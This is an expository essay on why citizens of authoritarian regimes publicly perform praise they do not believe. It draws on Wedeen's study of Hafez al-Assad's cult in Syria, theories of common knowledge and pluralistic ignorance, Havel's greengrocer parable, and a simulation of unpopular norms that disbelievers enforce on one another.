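# Compliance without belief: how regimes are obeyed by citizens who act "as if"

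## Why a regime would demand praise that nobody believes

Some authoritarian governments require their citizens to praise the ruler in public. People carry his portrait at parades, hang it in shop windows, chant his titles and sign oaths to him. Political scientists call this a cult of personality. In several well-studied countries, few people seem to have believed the praise, but they kept performing it for decades while their governments stayed firmly in power. Political scientists, anthropologists and economists have tried to explain how praise that persuades almost nobody to admire the leader could help keep a population obedient.

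Syria under President Hafez al-Assad did the most to raise this question. Newspapers, television and staged events praised Assad as the "father", the "gallant knight" and even the country's "premier pharmacist". Lisa Wedeen, a political scientist who studied his cult, told the online magazine Jadaliyya that most Syrians did not believe such claims, and that the people who wrote them did not either.

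Wedeen asked why a government as poor as Syria's would spend money on rituals that everyone could see were phony. In *Ambiguities after Asad*, an article from the weeks after Assad's death, Wedeen (2000) noted that a promised 25 per cent rise would bring public employees to 100 dollars a month, still too little to live on. Before the rise they earned about 80 dollars, while the state was also paying for posters, broadcasts and rallies, and for the working hours that the rallies used up.

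In *Acting "As If"*, Wedeen (1998) bases her claim about disbelief on two and a half years of fieldwork, over several stays between 1985 and 1996, and on open-ended interviews with more than 100 people. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people in a police state are careful about what they say. But they included prominent officials and leaders of the regime's mass organisations as well as dissidents, so she did not hear only from the opposition.

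Other observers saw little in the same portraits. The American journalist Milton Viorst, after repeated visits to Damascus, wrote in 1994 that Assad "shunned the creation of a personality cult", according to Middle East Quarterly's 2001 review of Wedeen's book, *Ambiguities of Domination*. The mistake is understandable if praise that convinces nobody looks like mere decoration.

Wedeen later called her original question narrow because it covered only the small part of official rhetoric that was flagrantly false. Syrians may well have believed other things their government told them.

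### Syria and the late socialist states

Hafez al-Assad, a general in the ruling Ba'ath Party, took power in a coup in November 1970. He became president in March 1971 and ruled until he died on 10 June 2000. His son Bashar succeeded him and ruled until he was overthrown on 8 December 2024. Posters of Hafez spread from the coup onward, but according to Wedeen, the most extravagant praise entered ordinary people's vocabulary only in the 1980s.

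The other main body of evidence comes from the Soviet Union and its European allies from roughly the 1960s to the late 1980s, a period that scholars call late socialism. The mass terror of Stalin's time was over, the ruling communist parties looked permanent, and official language had settled into fixed formulas. Citizens saw these formulas on factory walls and in shop windows. At meetings at work or school, somebody read out a prepared resolution and everybody raised a hand. Workplaces sent contingents with banners to the May Day parade and, in the Soviet Union, to another on 7 November, the anniversary of the 1917 revolution. Elections every few years offered one approved candidate for each seat, or one approved list, and the authorities typically announced a turnout close to 100 per cent.

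Much of this ritual honoured the party, Lenin and the communist future more than a living leader, although Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania had a personality cult comparable to Assad's. Most Eastern European governments lost power in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

### What the usual explanations leave out

Social scientists mostly explain obedience by legitimacy, material benefit or fear. All three played some part in Syria, but none explains well why the regime would demand praise that nobody believed, such as the claim that Hafez al-Assad was the country's "premier pharmacist".

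Legitimacy means that subjects accept a government's right to rule. For example, a woman pays a tax she dislikes because she thinks an elected parliament is entitled to levy it. Wedeen grants that some Syrians genuinely admired Assad. But a government trying to earn acceptance would presumably choose claims that people might believe, such as claims about roads, schools or the years without a coup. Calling a career officer the nation's leading pharmacist invites ridicule. Wedeen objects that concepts like legitimacy and charisma presuppose belief or emotional commitment, which the cult did not produce. In the new preface to *Ambiguities of Domination* (2015), a reissue of her 1999 book, she goes further and questions whether legitimacy is a useful concept for analysing authoritarian regimes. But even if the concept is useful, and even if half of Syria had thought Assad the rightful president,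 that would not explain the absurd titles.

Material benefit is a simpler explanation: a clerk votes for the ruling party because his job and subsidised flat depend on it. The Syrian state did provide goods and services, and Wedeen thinks it gained some real loyalty in return. Its welfare policies protected students, teachers and salaried professionals, among others. However, she attributes that loyalty to the regime rather than the cult, and the money spent on portraits could have gone to wages. If an employer makes attending rallies a condition of the job, material benefit explains why the clerk attends, but not why the state wants him to chant rather than work unpaid overtime.

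The remaining explanation is fear, as when a man says nothing about food prices because the police took his neighbour away. Syrians had good reason to be cautious. The regime tortured prisoners, and in 1982 it crushed the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist opposition movement, in the city of Hama. In a review of the 1999 edition, Lawson wrote that first-time visitors to Damascus noticed groups of armed men and the massive portraits that loomed over them. Scholars had written almost exclusively about the armed men. Lawson quotes Wedeen's reply that explanations by outright coercion "remain incomplete".

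Fear explains silence well, but the rituals demanded speech. A government that can imprison its critics would seem to have no need to make people praise it. Wedeen also reports that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s while the cult carried on and obedience held. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the cult had partly replaced repression in securing obedience, because people who remembered Hama did not have to see it repeated to stay afraid.

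It is also possible that nobody planned the excesses. Officials under a dictator compete in flattery, each going a little further than the last, and none of them can safely propose to stop. That might well be how a president came to be praised as a pharmacist. Having to repeat the phrase could still have had a real effect on the population, whether or not anyone in the palace intended it.

### Believing, accepting, expecting and complying

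Much of the confusion about such regimes comes from the word "support", which can mean four things. A person may believe a particular claim, such as the one about the pharmacist. She may accept the ruler's right to rule. She may expect other people to comply with his demands. And she may comply herself, which means doing what the regime requires for whatever reason.

Any of these can occur without the others. A committed Ba'athist could think Assad the rightful president and still find the claim about pharmacy embarrassing. Someone else could believe the government when it says it has built a dam, yet consider it illegitimate. An exile in Paris could be sure that everyone in Damascus will turn out for the parade without taking part.

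In an invented example set in Damascus in the late 1980s, a headmaster tells his teachers to bring their classes to a rally for the president. One teacher thinks the slogans are ridiculous and that a man who seized power in a coup has no right to it. Still, she expects her colleagues to go, because they all went last time. If she stayed at home, she would gain a free afternoon and some self-respect, but she would be the only one of the school's forty teachers missing, and the headmaster would have to account for her absence to somebody. Staying away would also do nothing to the regime, so she goes and helps hold up a placard.

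If she had expected thirty of the forty to stay away, she might have stayed at home as well, since a headmaster can't easily report thirty people and would probably rather not admit to having lost control of them. Her beliefs and her view of the president would be the same in both cases, so the change in her decision would come only from what she expected the others to do.

Fear still matters here, because if there were no penalty for staying away, her colleagues' plans would hardly matter to her. But the same amount of fear fills the square in one version and leaves it half empty in the other. Her attendance also affects the next rally, because the other thirty-nine, including any who dislike the president as much as she does, see her in the crowd and will remember it when that rally comes. A foreign journalist counting heads could not tell her from an admirer, and perhaps the teacher next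 to her couldn't either.

### What people know about one another

The teacher's choice depends on what she thinks her colleagues will do, and theirs depends partly on what they think she will do. Philosophers and game theorists describe situations like this using the concept of common knowledge, which is stricter than the everyday phrase. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If everyone knows it but some of those further conditions fail, it is only mutual knowledge.

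The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between private and common knowledge with a class waiting for a teacher. Every student has privately heard that the teacher will be late, and each may think she is the only one who has. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the teacher, but they all now know that the others know.

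The gap matters wherever people want to act only if others act too. The political scientist Michael Chwe calls these situations coordination problems. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) gives the example of two colleagues separated by the crowd on a packed bus. A friend shouts from the pavement that they should get off and join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but mainly for the other's company. One of them sees his colleague look up at the shout, but he isn't sure that she saw him notice, so he stays on the bus even though both heard the invitation.

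Chwe argues more broadly that public ceremonies solve problems of this sort. People are more willing to support an authority when more of the people around them support it, and at a ceremony each member of the audience can see what the rest are seeing. So a ceremony may strengthen a ruler by being public, apart from any effect its content has.

Some field evidence suggests that publicity has an effect of its own. Chwe's *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015) describes research by Eric Arias in a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, on an audio soap opera made to discourage violence against women. People who listened to it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes did change when the same programme was played over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. Only the publicity varied, but this was one small community where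 nobody was punished for not paying attention, so conditions were quite different from those in Damascus.

Nobody can think an infinite series of thoughts about thoughts. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested how people manage without one. Participants read short stories in which, for example, two neighbours witness a car crash together, or one only hears about it from a roommate, who adds that the other neighbour saw it. They then rated their confidence that the characters held beliefs about each other's beliefs, up to six layers deep. For events witnessed together, average confidence fell only from 87.7 per cent that the characters knew of the event to 72.5 per cent at six layers. Asked indirectly about beliefs of any depth, participants judged them justified 63.3 per cent of the time when the event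 was public and 23.3 per cent when the knowledge was one-sided. People apparently treat "we all saw it together" as a shortcut. They also overuse it, since the correct figure for one-sided knowledge was zero.

In a related situation, called pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others accept it. For example, everyone in an office might stay until eight in the evening even though each employee thinks the custom is pointless. Each sees the others at their desks, concludes that they must approve of it, and stays too, which misleads the others in the same way.

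People can lack common knowledge without misjudging what others believe. The teacher in Damascus might think that most of her colleagues truly revere the president, in which case she is a victim of pluralistic ignorance. Or she might know that they don't, but still expect them at the rally. She marches either way. An honest opinion poll, if someone could publish one, would shock her in the first case. In the second, she would learn nothing new from it, because she already knows what her colleagues believe but lacks any assurance about what they would do.

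"The Emperor's New Clothes" is the usual parable for praise that nobody believes. Pinker points out in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* that the boy who says the emperor is naked tells the crowd nothing new, but he says it where everyone can hear, and deference turns into ridicule. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, though, nobody checks who attends. In a real dictatorship, people could all find the praise ridiculous, know that everyone else did too, and still turn up because they were sure that everyone else would.

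That possibility makes sense of the otherwise paradoxical thesis that public performance can itself produce obedience, even where few people believe what they perform. Wedeen calls this acting "as if", meaning that citizens behaved in public as though they revered a leader whom they did not revere. She argues that the purpose of the cult was to produce this behaviour. The thesis could be wrong if many more people believed than later admitted it, or if the prisons would have kept everyone just as obedient without the parades.

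## How Syria's cult of Hafez al-Assad produced obedience

Wedeen gathered much of her evidence by living among the people who had to perform the rituals. She first went to Syria in 1985 to study Arabic and lodged with a Lebanese family in an affluent part of Damascus. On later stays, according to *Acting "As If"*, she lived in the women's dormitories at the University of Damascus, in Palestinian refugee camps and in flats in or near two middle-class neighbourhoods. Her interviewees included peasants, sports coaches, school principals and film directors. She also studied jokes, cartoons, films, television comedies and other such things that Syrians made for one another.

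Evidence of this kind is good for learning how a ritual looks to the people who take part in it. A student back from a rally might mock it to the woman in the next room but never to a stranger with a questionnaire. However, a hundred or so interviews aren't enough to estimate what share of Syrians disbelieved, and nearly all the places where Wedeen lived were in the capital. The interviews also can't establish how much obedience the cult caused, because there was no comparable country with the same police but no cult. Wedeen inferred the rituals' effects from what people said and did, so her conclusions about those effects depend on whether that inference is sound.

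### The soldiers' dreams

A story that Wedeen heard during her fieldwork, a few days after it supposedly happened, illustrates the reasoning. A high-ranking officer visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One soldier stepped forward and said he had seen the leader's image in the sky, and that the men had climbed ladders of fire to kiss it. The next had seen the leader crush the sun in his hand, darkening the earth until the leader's own face lit it up again. One man after another told a similar dream, until a soldier whom Wedeen calls M stepped forward, saluted and said, "I saw that my mother is a prostitute in your bedroom." M was beaten and discharged from the army. He later explained that he had meant his country was a whore.

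The officer asked the soldiers to report their dreams. He could not check their answers and presumably had no use for them. Although he had not asked for praise, the soldiers understood that he wanted it, and they could produce it on the spot in the right style. They must have heard a great deal of such language before.

The first soldier to speak could have described a dull dream about his village to see whether the officer would let it pass. Once five or six men had spoken, a dull dream would have sounded like a refusal. Each answer made it harder for the next man to say something different, even if no speaker intended that.

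Each man also learned that the others would say what an officer wanted to hear, in front of everyone, and they learned the same about him. He still couldn't tell whether they loved Assad, since a man might talk about ladders of fire either way. Anyone who had wondered whether the regiment would stick together in refusing an order could conclude that it would not.

M saluted and reported a dream, which was literally all the officer had ordered. The beating confirmed to everyone present that the order had really been for something else. M may have had the satisfaction of saying what he thought, but his comrades saw him punished for it.

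Wedeen heard the story from a close friend of M, whom she describes as one of her most reliable sources. People tend to improve a story like this when they retell it, and the dreams are suspiciously well made. An embellished version would still show what a well-informed Syrian found believable about his own army, but it would be poor evidence of what happened in that particular line of men. The account above of what each soldier learned from the others is an inference from the situation, not something the soldiers reported.

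### Six effects of the rituals

Wedeen calls this kind of control disciplinary-symbolic power, meaning control that a government gains by making people take part in symbols and rituals rather than by punishing or paying them. The journal *PS: Political Science and Politics* marked the twentieth anniversary of her book with a symposium that included her reply, *Symposium Response to Commentators Honoring Ambiguities of Domination* (2021). In the same symposium, the political scientist Adria Lawrence separates six effects that the book attributes to the cult. It gave people guidelines for speech and behaviour, gave officials occasions to enforce obedience, and displayed that obedience to onlookers. It also worked somewhat like advertising, made participants complicit, and tired people out while cluttering public space.

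The guidelines gave people something safe to say at almost any awkward moment, whereas a list of forbidden topics would have left them guessing about everything else. Assad's younger brother Rif'at had tried to seize power in 1984, and some people expected him to return to Syria and try again. After Assad died in June 2000, one of Rif'at's sons went on television to distance himself from his father and declared, as Wedeen reports, "We have no father other than Hafiz al-Asad." He used a formula every Syrian knew, that of the leader as father, to show which side he was on.

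However, phrases don't have to be ridiculous to serve as guidelines. People could have learned what was safe equally well from a phrase like "our respected president." *Acting "As If"* notes in its abstract that citizens could also turn the cult's symbols against the regime. M arguably did so when he was asked to praise the nation's father and instead described a dream about his mother.

Rallies and oaths also gave officials regular opportunities to demand obedience and see who withheld it. Without them, a disloyal person who kept quiet might have gone years without being exposed. In December 1995, to mark 25 years of Assad's rule, the government released about 1,200 political prisoners on condition that they sign a loyalty oath. Probably no one in the security services believed that the signatures showed a change in loyalty. But each man who signed had submitted once more before he went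 home, and both he and the officials knew it. Almost any compulsory chore, such as a weekly roll call or unpaid roadwork, would also have tested obedience, so this purpose does not explain why officials wanted praise in particular.

Praise has an advantage over roadworks when other people are watching. Syrians saw images of fellow citizens holding up placards that together formed Assad's face, or signing oaths in blood, and they passed his portrait in shop windows. They couldn't see into these people's minds, but they could see that the people had done as the regime required. Wedeen argues that this gave Syrians throughout the country an impression of Assad's power that was independent of his readiness to use it. In her view, absurd performances did this best, because they left little doubt that most Syrians would usually do as they were told. (Economists have since built formal models in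 which propaganda signals strength in a similar way.)

It is less clear how much the display added once people were used to it. Someone who has seen twenty full parades learns little from another, unless she has reason to think the regime has weakened since. So perhaps the display mattered most after shocks. Wedeen's chronology fits this reasonably well, because she dates the spread of the most extravagant language among ordinary Syrians to the years after the fighting in Hama in 1982 and Rif'at's attempt to take power in 1984.

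Repeated exposure might have helped Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar succeed him, much as people may choose a soft drink they have often seen advertised even though few believe it will make them happy. After Bashar's older brother Basil died in a car accident in 1994, posters showed the three Assads together for the next six years. The captions typically called Hafez "The Leader", Basil "The Example" and Bashar "The Future". Syrians didn't have to find the posters persuasive to become familiar with Bashar, and they saw no rival's face beside his. He took over peacefully in June 2000.

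Wedeen takes the peaceful transition to Bashar as a sign that the official rhetoric was effective. This is weak evidence, because the security services were also involved. Assad's biographer Patrick Seale reported that people credited General Bahjat Sulayman, head of the internal branch of state security, with managing the succession. With men like him in charge, Bashar might have taken over just as smoothly without the rhetoric.

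The claim about complicity starts from the fact that everyone who takes part in a ritual adds a little to the pressure on everyone else, as the soldiers did with their dreams. Václav Havel had made a similar claim about communist Czechoslovakia. Lawrence doubts that complicity worked as Wedeen suggests, and the doubt seems well founded, because the word can mean two things. If being complicit means helping to keep the system going, the teacher who holds up a placard at a rally is complicit whatever she feels. But it could also mean that she feels implicated by her own small part, and so is slower to condemn the officials above her. That would be a powerful form of control, but people can easily excuse themselves when they think they had no choice. Wedeen herself writes that Syrians who laughed together at the cult were affirming "their shared status as unwilling conscripts", and conscripts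 do not usually feel responsible for what they are forced to do.

Wedeen also argues that the slogans cluttered public space and drained citizens' political energies. The clutter is easy to picture, since a wall covered with portraits of three Assads has no room for other posters. The fatigue is harder to establish. Lawrence doubts that it should be treated as distinct from apathy, and the two do look much alike from outside, because citizens who are worn out by politics and citizens who never cared about it both stay out of it.

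If the rituals stop, people exhausted by them should regain an interest in politics, while apathetic people should remain uninterested. A partial test came in 2000, when Bashar al-Assad reportedly ordered his picture removed from all non-governmental buildings. A brief political opening followed, known as the Damascus Spring. But people also had reason to be less afraid in those months, so their new interest in politics is not good evidence that the slogans had been exhausting them.

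### What disbelief added

Most of these effects could also occur in a country of sincere admirers, who would still need to know the right phrases and could still get tired of parades. The exception is what the display shows onlookers. If the soldiers in M's line had all adored Assad, their dreams would have shown loyalty, and an onlooker would have concluded that the president was popular. Popularity is useful to a ruler, but the same men might stop admiring him after a lost war or two bad harvests.

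Soldiers who tell the same dreams but find the exercise ridiculous are displaying obedience. Onlookers learn that the president can get what he wants from people who do not like him, and presumably could still do so if the harvests failed. This is why Wedeen writes that the cult was powerful in part because it was unbelievable.

This works only if onlookers can tell obedience from loyalty, and the absurdity of the claims helps them do so. A man who says that Assad brought stability might well mean it, but hardly anyone could sincerely call Assad the premier pharmacist, so onlookers would recognize that as obedience. If this is right, a regime that toned down its claims to make them more credible would weaken the display.

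Not everyone in the audience had to see through the display. A young conscript who took the ladders of fire for real devotion would have thought he was surrounded by devotees, and so would have kept quiet. The officer could be content whether the conscript believed the display or saw through it. Some people presumably half believed, and Wedeen gave them more attention in her 2019 book, *Authoritarian Apprehensions*, which is the subject of MERIP's *Ambivalence and Desire in Revolutionary Syria* (2020).

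### Is it only fear?

A sceptic could accept most of this and still say that it is fear of punishment under another name. The argument goes roughly like this:

- People who refused to perform could expect punishment, as M found out.
- Without that prospect, few people who disbelieved would have gone on performing.
- The effects that Wedeen describes all rely on the threat. Guidelines for safe speech are worthless unless other speech is dangerous, and she herself says that the images spread "credible threats" of punishment.
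- So it was the punishment that produced obedience, and the portraits only reminded people of it.

Syrians interviewed after the uprising of 2011 give the sceptic a good deal of support. Pearlman's *Narratives of Fear in Syria* drew on interviews with 200 refugees and found that fear was a pillar of the state's coercive authority before the uprising. In the conference paper *Trajectories of Fear in Syria*, Pearlman (2015) said more directly that surveillance and repression generated obedience. She wrote in an opinion piece posted by Northwestern University (2016) that a large majority of the people she met opposed the regime. They were also looking back from exile after a war had begun, so they may remember the earlier decades as more frightening than other Syrians would. But she interviewed about twice as many people as Wedeen did, and she could speak to them outside the country.

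Another political scientist, Ismail, in *The Rule of Violence*, her 2018 book on Syria under both Assads, treats the detention camp and the massacre as the regime's two main means of governing. On her account, Syrians learned from the massacres at Hama how to behave towards the regime's agents from the early 1980s onward. Many people who lived elsewhere never learned how many had died, but they feared that the regime would "do Hama again". The security services kept kiosks on city street corners and routinely assaulted people going about their business. In 2011, some young activists' families told them for the first time how relatives had died in 1982, hoping that the details would keep them from protesting.

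Ismail also points out that the authorities combined the killing with the ceremonies. In 1980 and 1982 they held mass rallies in support of the military assaults on Aleppo and Hama, and coordinated them with events such as the inauguration of dams and the distribution of seeds. Someone at one of those rallies could hardly have separated the symbols from the violence.

Lawrence considers the objection but does not think it defeats Wedeen's argument. The first two premises look right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because an effect can rely on fear without being fear. The officer could deal with M because M was one man. If half the regiment had told M's dream, the officer would have faced a mutiny, and threatening beatings and discharges would have done little. Like the teacher deciding about the rally, each soldier had to guess what the others would do, and the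 soldiers answered that question publicly when they recounted dreams as ordered.

Frightened people also need to know what to do. A frightened soldier who had never heard the official language might have stayed silent, or flattered the visiting officer instead of the president. The other men knew what to say to stay safe because they had heard that language for years.

The rituals seem to have made a given amount of repression more effective, but it is much harder to argue that they could have worked without it. If the regime had closed its prisons in 1985 and kept the posters, the soldiers would probably have stopped having such dreams before long. Wedeen does not really claim otherwise, since she writes that the cult displaced overt coercion in the 1990s but did not replace it.

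Nobody knows how much obedience the cult added to what repression alone would have produced. A good test would compare two governments with similar prisons and past massacres, only one of which demanded absurd praise. Syria alone can't settle the question, because the extravagant rhetoric spread among ordinary people just after the Hama massacre, when they also had new reason to fear the army.

Syrians could not talk about Hama in public, but they had to talk about Assad. A threat that officials never mention might lose its force, particularly for people too young to remember the massacre, and a compulsory rally would remind them of the regime's power without anyone naming Hama. If so, the cult helped sustain the threat in a way that violence alone could not have. This is conjecture, and Ismail's evidence is somewhat against it, since she finds that the memory of Hama survived thirty years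 of silence very well.

### Permitted satire and shared jokes

The same government that demanded the praise let Syrians watch films and television comedies that criticised the political order. Wedeen explains this as a tacit agreement, according to The Tufts Daily's *The Strike Zone Critical Art as Resistance in Syria* (2021). Artists could imply dissatisfaction as long as they did not denounce the regime directly, and their work gave the public a "safety valve". Syrians called this *tanfis*, which means blowing off steam.

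MERIP's *Dramas of the Authoritarian State* (2012) describes a later case from Bashar's time, the television serial *Fawq al-Saqf*. An official agency commissioned it, and its scriptwriters had written for *Spotlight*, a comedy that many considered among the most daring in Syrian history when it aired in 2001. The director was not openly aligned with the regime. The serial had all the ingredients of *tanfis*, including official backing for its criticism.

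But Wedeen thinks satire also showed people that others shared their disbelief, which the regime could not have wanted. A person who sees everyone else obey may feel alone in not believing. When somebody tells a joke about the president and the whole room laughs, everyone there learns that they are not alone. In one joke, told about Assad and several other presidents, an aide reports that more than 99 per cent of voters have chosen him and asks what more he could want. The president replies that he wants the names of the people who voted against him.

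The joke helps explain why Wedeen thinks laughter could also sustain the system. The people who laugh agree that the election is a farce, but also that voting against the president would be foolish, because he will find out who did it. The joke ends pluralistic ignorance in the room, since nobody there can still think the others are sincere. But it gives no one a reason to expect the others to stay away from the next rally. If anything, each person has learned that the others go even though they find it ridiculous, so disbelief is evidently not enough to keep people at home. Wedeen cites the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who argued that people who keep an ironic distance from what they are doing are still complying, and that compliance is what counts politically.

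The political scientist James Scott took a more hopeful view of mockery in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He used the term "hidden transcript" for what subordinates say about the powerful out of their hearing, and "public transcript" for the deference they perform in front of them. Farm labourers might bow to the landlord in the morning and make fun of him in the kitchen that evening. Scott thought such talk built the shared grievances and confidence that people would need for practical resistance, and he rejected the idea that it merely relieved frustration.

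Much Syrian satire does not fit Scott's description, because it was not hidden. The state sometimes paid for it, and officials could watch the same comedies as everyone else. The people who wrote the slogans did not believe them either, so ordinary Syrians had no great secret to keep from them. Forbidden jokes among friends are closer to what Scott had in mind, but Wedeen disagrees with him about their effect. She thinks people can share their contempt for a regime and be no nearer to disobeying it.

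Events in Syria do not clearly favour either Wedeen or Scott. For decades people told jokes, watched satire and mostly stayed obedient, as one would expect from Wedeen's account. During the 2011 uprising, people in the town of Kafranbel became known for their satirical cartoons against the regime. Scott could reasonably have said that the earlier years of joking were practice for this open defiance.

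In later work on comedy under Bashar, Wedeen writes that the television director Allayth Hajju's programmes help perpetuate the existing order's ideology and also provide "some openings" for an oppositional consciousness. This may well be true, but it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it, since a quiet country would fit the first claim and a revolt would fit the second. It would be more informative to know whether the Syrians who shared the most jokes before 2011 were quicker or slower than others to join the protests.

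## Havel's greengrocer and citizens who enforce what they do not believe

Syrians who laughed at the president's titles still went to his rallies. Václav Havel, a Czech playwright and dissident who later became president, described similar behaviour in communist Czechoslovakia some twenty years before Wedeen published her work on Syria. He was particularly interested in the pressure that ordinary people put on one another. The army punished M for describing the wrong dream, but in Havel's story the people who punish a man for refusing to perform include his own managers, and most of them act without conviction.

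### The slogan in the shop window

In *The Power of the Powerless*, Havel (1978) imagines the manager of a fruit and vegetable shop. Headquarters sends him a poster with the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" along with the onions and carrots, and he puts it all in the window. He has probably never thought about how the workers of the world might unite. He displays the poster because he has done so for years, everyone else does, and somebody might accuse him of disloyalty if he didn't.

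Literally, the poster is an appeal to workers in every country. Havel thinks that by displaying it, the greengrocer is telling his superiors and any informers that he knows what he must do, does it, and therefore has the right to be left in peace. They understand him because everyone knows the code.

Havel then imagines that headquarters had sent a poster reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient." The greengrocer would have been ashamed to put it up, even though it was true. The official slogan spares him that shame, since he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting. It lets him hide his fear from his customers and to some extent from himself. Senior officials get the same benefit when they describe their wish to stay in power as service to the working class.

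In Havel's account, the slogan has to be respectable, whereas Wedeen thought absurd slogans worked best. A man can keep some dignity while displaying a call for workers to unite, but hardly while repeating that the president is the country's premier pharmacist. Perhaps a government can get people to display a respectable slogan with little prodding. An absurd one might take more force because it humiliates them more, but it would be better evidence of obedience.

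### How each sign adds to the pressure

The greengrocer's superiors already had plenty of evidence that he was obedient. He had voted as he should at trade union meetings and in elections, and had even signed the "anti-Charter", a declaration the authorities organised against Charter 77, a human rights petition Havel helped launch. His customers didn't need the poster either. Havel remarks that a woman who had stopped at the window could say whether the shop had tomatoes but probably not whether it had a slogan.

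Havel argues that people ignore each slogan but are well aware of all of them together. They see slogans on lampposts, on noticeboards and in other windows, and from what he calls this "panorama" they learn what everyone else is doing and what they had better do too. The woman at the window may have hung a similar slogan in her office corridor an hour before. When the greengrocer visits her office, he won't notice hers. But each put up a slogan partly because slogans were everywhere, and so helped to keep them everywhere. Like each teacher who attended the rally, each shopkeeper who displays the poster makes it riskier for the next one to refuse.

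Havel called this the "auto-totality" of society, meaning that citizens keep one another in line on the system's behalf. He called the system "post-totalitarian" because it no longer resembled a dictatorship in which a small armed group openly rules over everyone else, though he considered it totalitarian still. In such a dictatorship the rulers and the ruled are separate groups, but Havel thought that in Czechoslovakia the line between them ran through each person, who was both a victim of the system and one of its supports.

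Havel wrote that people like the greengrocer "live within a lie" even if they do not believe what the government tells them. It is enough that they behave as though they believed it, tolerate it in silence, or get along with the people who work for the government. This is close to what Wedeen calls acting "as if", but broader, because it includes people who merely keep quiet.

Havel wrote that one could "safely" assume that the overwhelming majority of shopkeepers never thought about their slogans, but he did not interview or count them. He had lived among such people all his life, so his assumption deserves some weight, but as an opponent of the government he also had an obvious reason to think that few people sincerely supported it.

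### When the greengrocer refuses

Havel next imagines that one day something in the greengrocer snaps. He stops putting up slogans and stops voting in elections he knows are a farce. He says what he thinks at political meetings and openly supports the people his conscience tells him to. Havel calls this an attempt to live within the truth. His argument depends on the greengrocer doing much more than taking down a sign. Customers who never noticed the slogan might not notice that it had gone, but people do notice a man who speaks his mind at a meeting.

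The greengrocer's superiors move him to the warehouse and cut his pay. He loses his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into university. His fellow workers begin to wonder about him. The authorities can impose these penalties without a trial because the state is the only employer.

The official who signs the transfer may privately think the greengrocer is right. But his superiors expect him to sign, and if he hesitates, somebody may ask why he is protecting a troublemaker. Similar pressure once led the greengrocer to hang up the poster. Punishing a dissenter thus becomes another ritual by which people show their loyalty.

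Havel argues that the regime punishes a greengrocer who openly refuses to pretend because the system depends on everyone behaving as though the official claims were true. As long as everyone does, people have nothing to compare the pretence with. One man who refuses shows the others that they are pretending and could stop, so he endangers the whole system, however little power he has.

Havel's own experience shows that the claim about universality, taken literally, is false. Around 240 people signed Charter 77 at first, and fewer than 2,000 had signed it by the end of 1989, in a country of about 15 million. The newspapers denounced it without printing it, and the government imprisoned several of its supporters, including Havel from 1979 to 1983. The Communist Party stayed in power until late 1989, so open refusal and general compliance coexisted for nearly thirteen years.

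It is also unclear what the greengrocer's neighbours would learn from him. They already know they are pretending, and most probably suspect that the others are too. They find out that somebody refused and what happened to him. If he is still stacking crates a month later and nobody has followed his example, they may well be more cautious than before. The anti-Charter suggests that a refusal can even produce more ritual, since a petition by a few hundred people led the authorities to collect thousands of signatures against it.

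Havel wrote that the consequences of a refusal were "incalculable", and did not claim that they would be immediate. He thought that people who live within a lie still have a suppressed wish for something better, and that this "hidden sphere" could produce support for a dissenter without warning. The mass protests of 1989 are consistent with this account, but another ten years without protests would have been too. The harshness of the punishments does not prove that the refusals were dangerous either, because officials who punish to protect themselves, as Havel says they do, will also punish harmless refusals.

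A more defensible claim is that one refusal threatens the system if enough other people are nearly ready to refuse and can see that others would join them. Formal models of cascades of open dissent make this condition precise. Mark Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, applied the greengrocer's story to countries that had praised a "rules-based" international order while knowing it was partly false. Governments may find it easier than shopkeepers to stop pretending, because a few dozen of them can agree in advance to stop together.

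### Why disbelievers might punish one another

The greengrocer's compliance is easy to understand, but it is harder to see why a colleague who is just as tired of the slogans would join in criticising him, especially if nobody had ordered her to.

People may comply because they imagine that others would punish them for refusing, when hardly anyone would. Such an order is fragile, since a single unpunished refusal reveals the mistake, as in "The Emperor's New Clothes". In *The Emperor's Dilemma*, Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) describe a more stable order, in which the punishment is real and comes mostly from people who don't believe. Someone who complies without believing may worry that others can tell, and psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how well others can read their thoughts and feelings. She can make herself look like a believer by criticising a person who refuses.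 But this adds to the pressure on everyone else with private doubts, and gives them the same reason to criticise others.

To find out whether this could spread through a population, they built a computer simulation of 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Fewer than one per cent were true believers, who always followed the norm. Everyone else privately opposed it, some more firmly than others. At the start, people acted on their own convictions and nobody pressured anyone else.

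Each simulated disbeliever then looks at her neighbours. Let *p* be the number of them pressing for compliance, minus the number pressing for defiance, divided by eight. Let *S* be the strength of her own conviction, which lies somewhere between 0 and 0.38. She follows two rules:

- She complies if *p* > *S*.
- She also presses her neighbours to comply if *p* > *S* + 0.125.

The extra 0.125 represents the effort of putting pressure on others and equals one additional neighbour out of eight. For example, a woman with a conviction of 0.2 complies once two of her neighbours press her (2/8 = 0.25), provided none press the other way. If a third joins them (3/8 = 0.375), she starts pressing other people herself.

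True believers press their neighbours whenever more than one in eight of them defies the norm. If three believers live side by side, a disbeliever who borders on all three faces pressure of 0.375, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of disbelievers into enforcers. Those with firmer convictions may resist for a while, but once several neighbours have given in, people further out also border on three enforcers. This continues until nearly everyone enforces a norm that almost nobody wants. The believers can then stop enforcing it, because everyone around them already complies.

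The outcome depended heavily on who could see whom. Five believers scattered at random among 995 disbelievers had no effect, and neither did a tiny minority when everyone could observe the entire population. When the researchers rewired more than a tenth of the ties at random, giving people contacts in distant parts of the grid, the cascades did not occur. Neighbourhoods then overlapped too little for the pressure to build up, and people could judge more accurately how unpopular the norm was.

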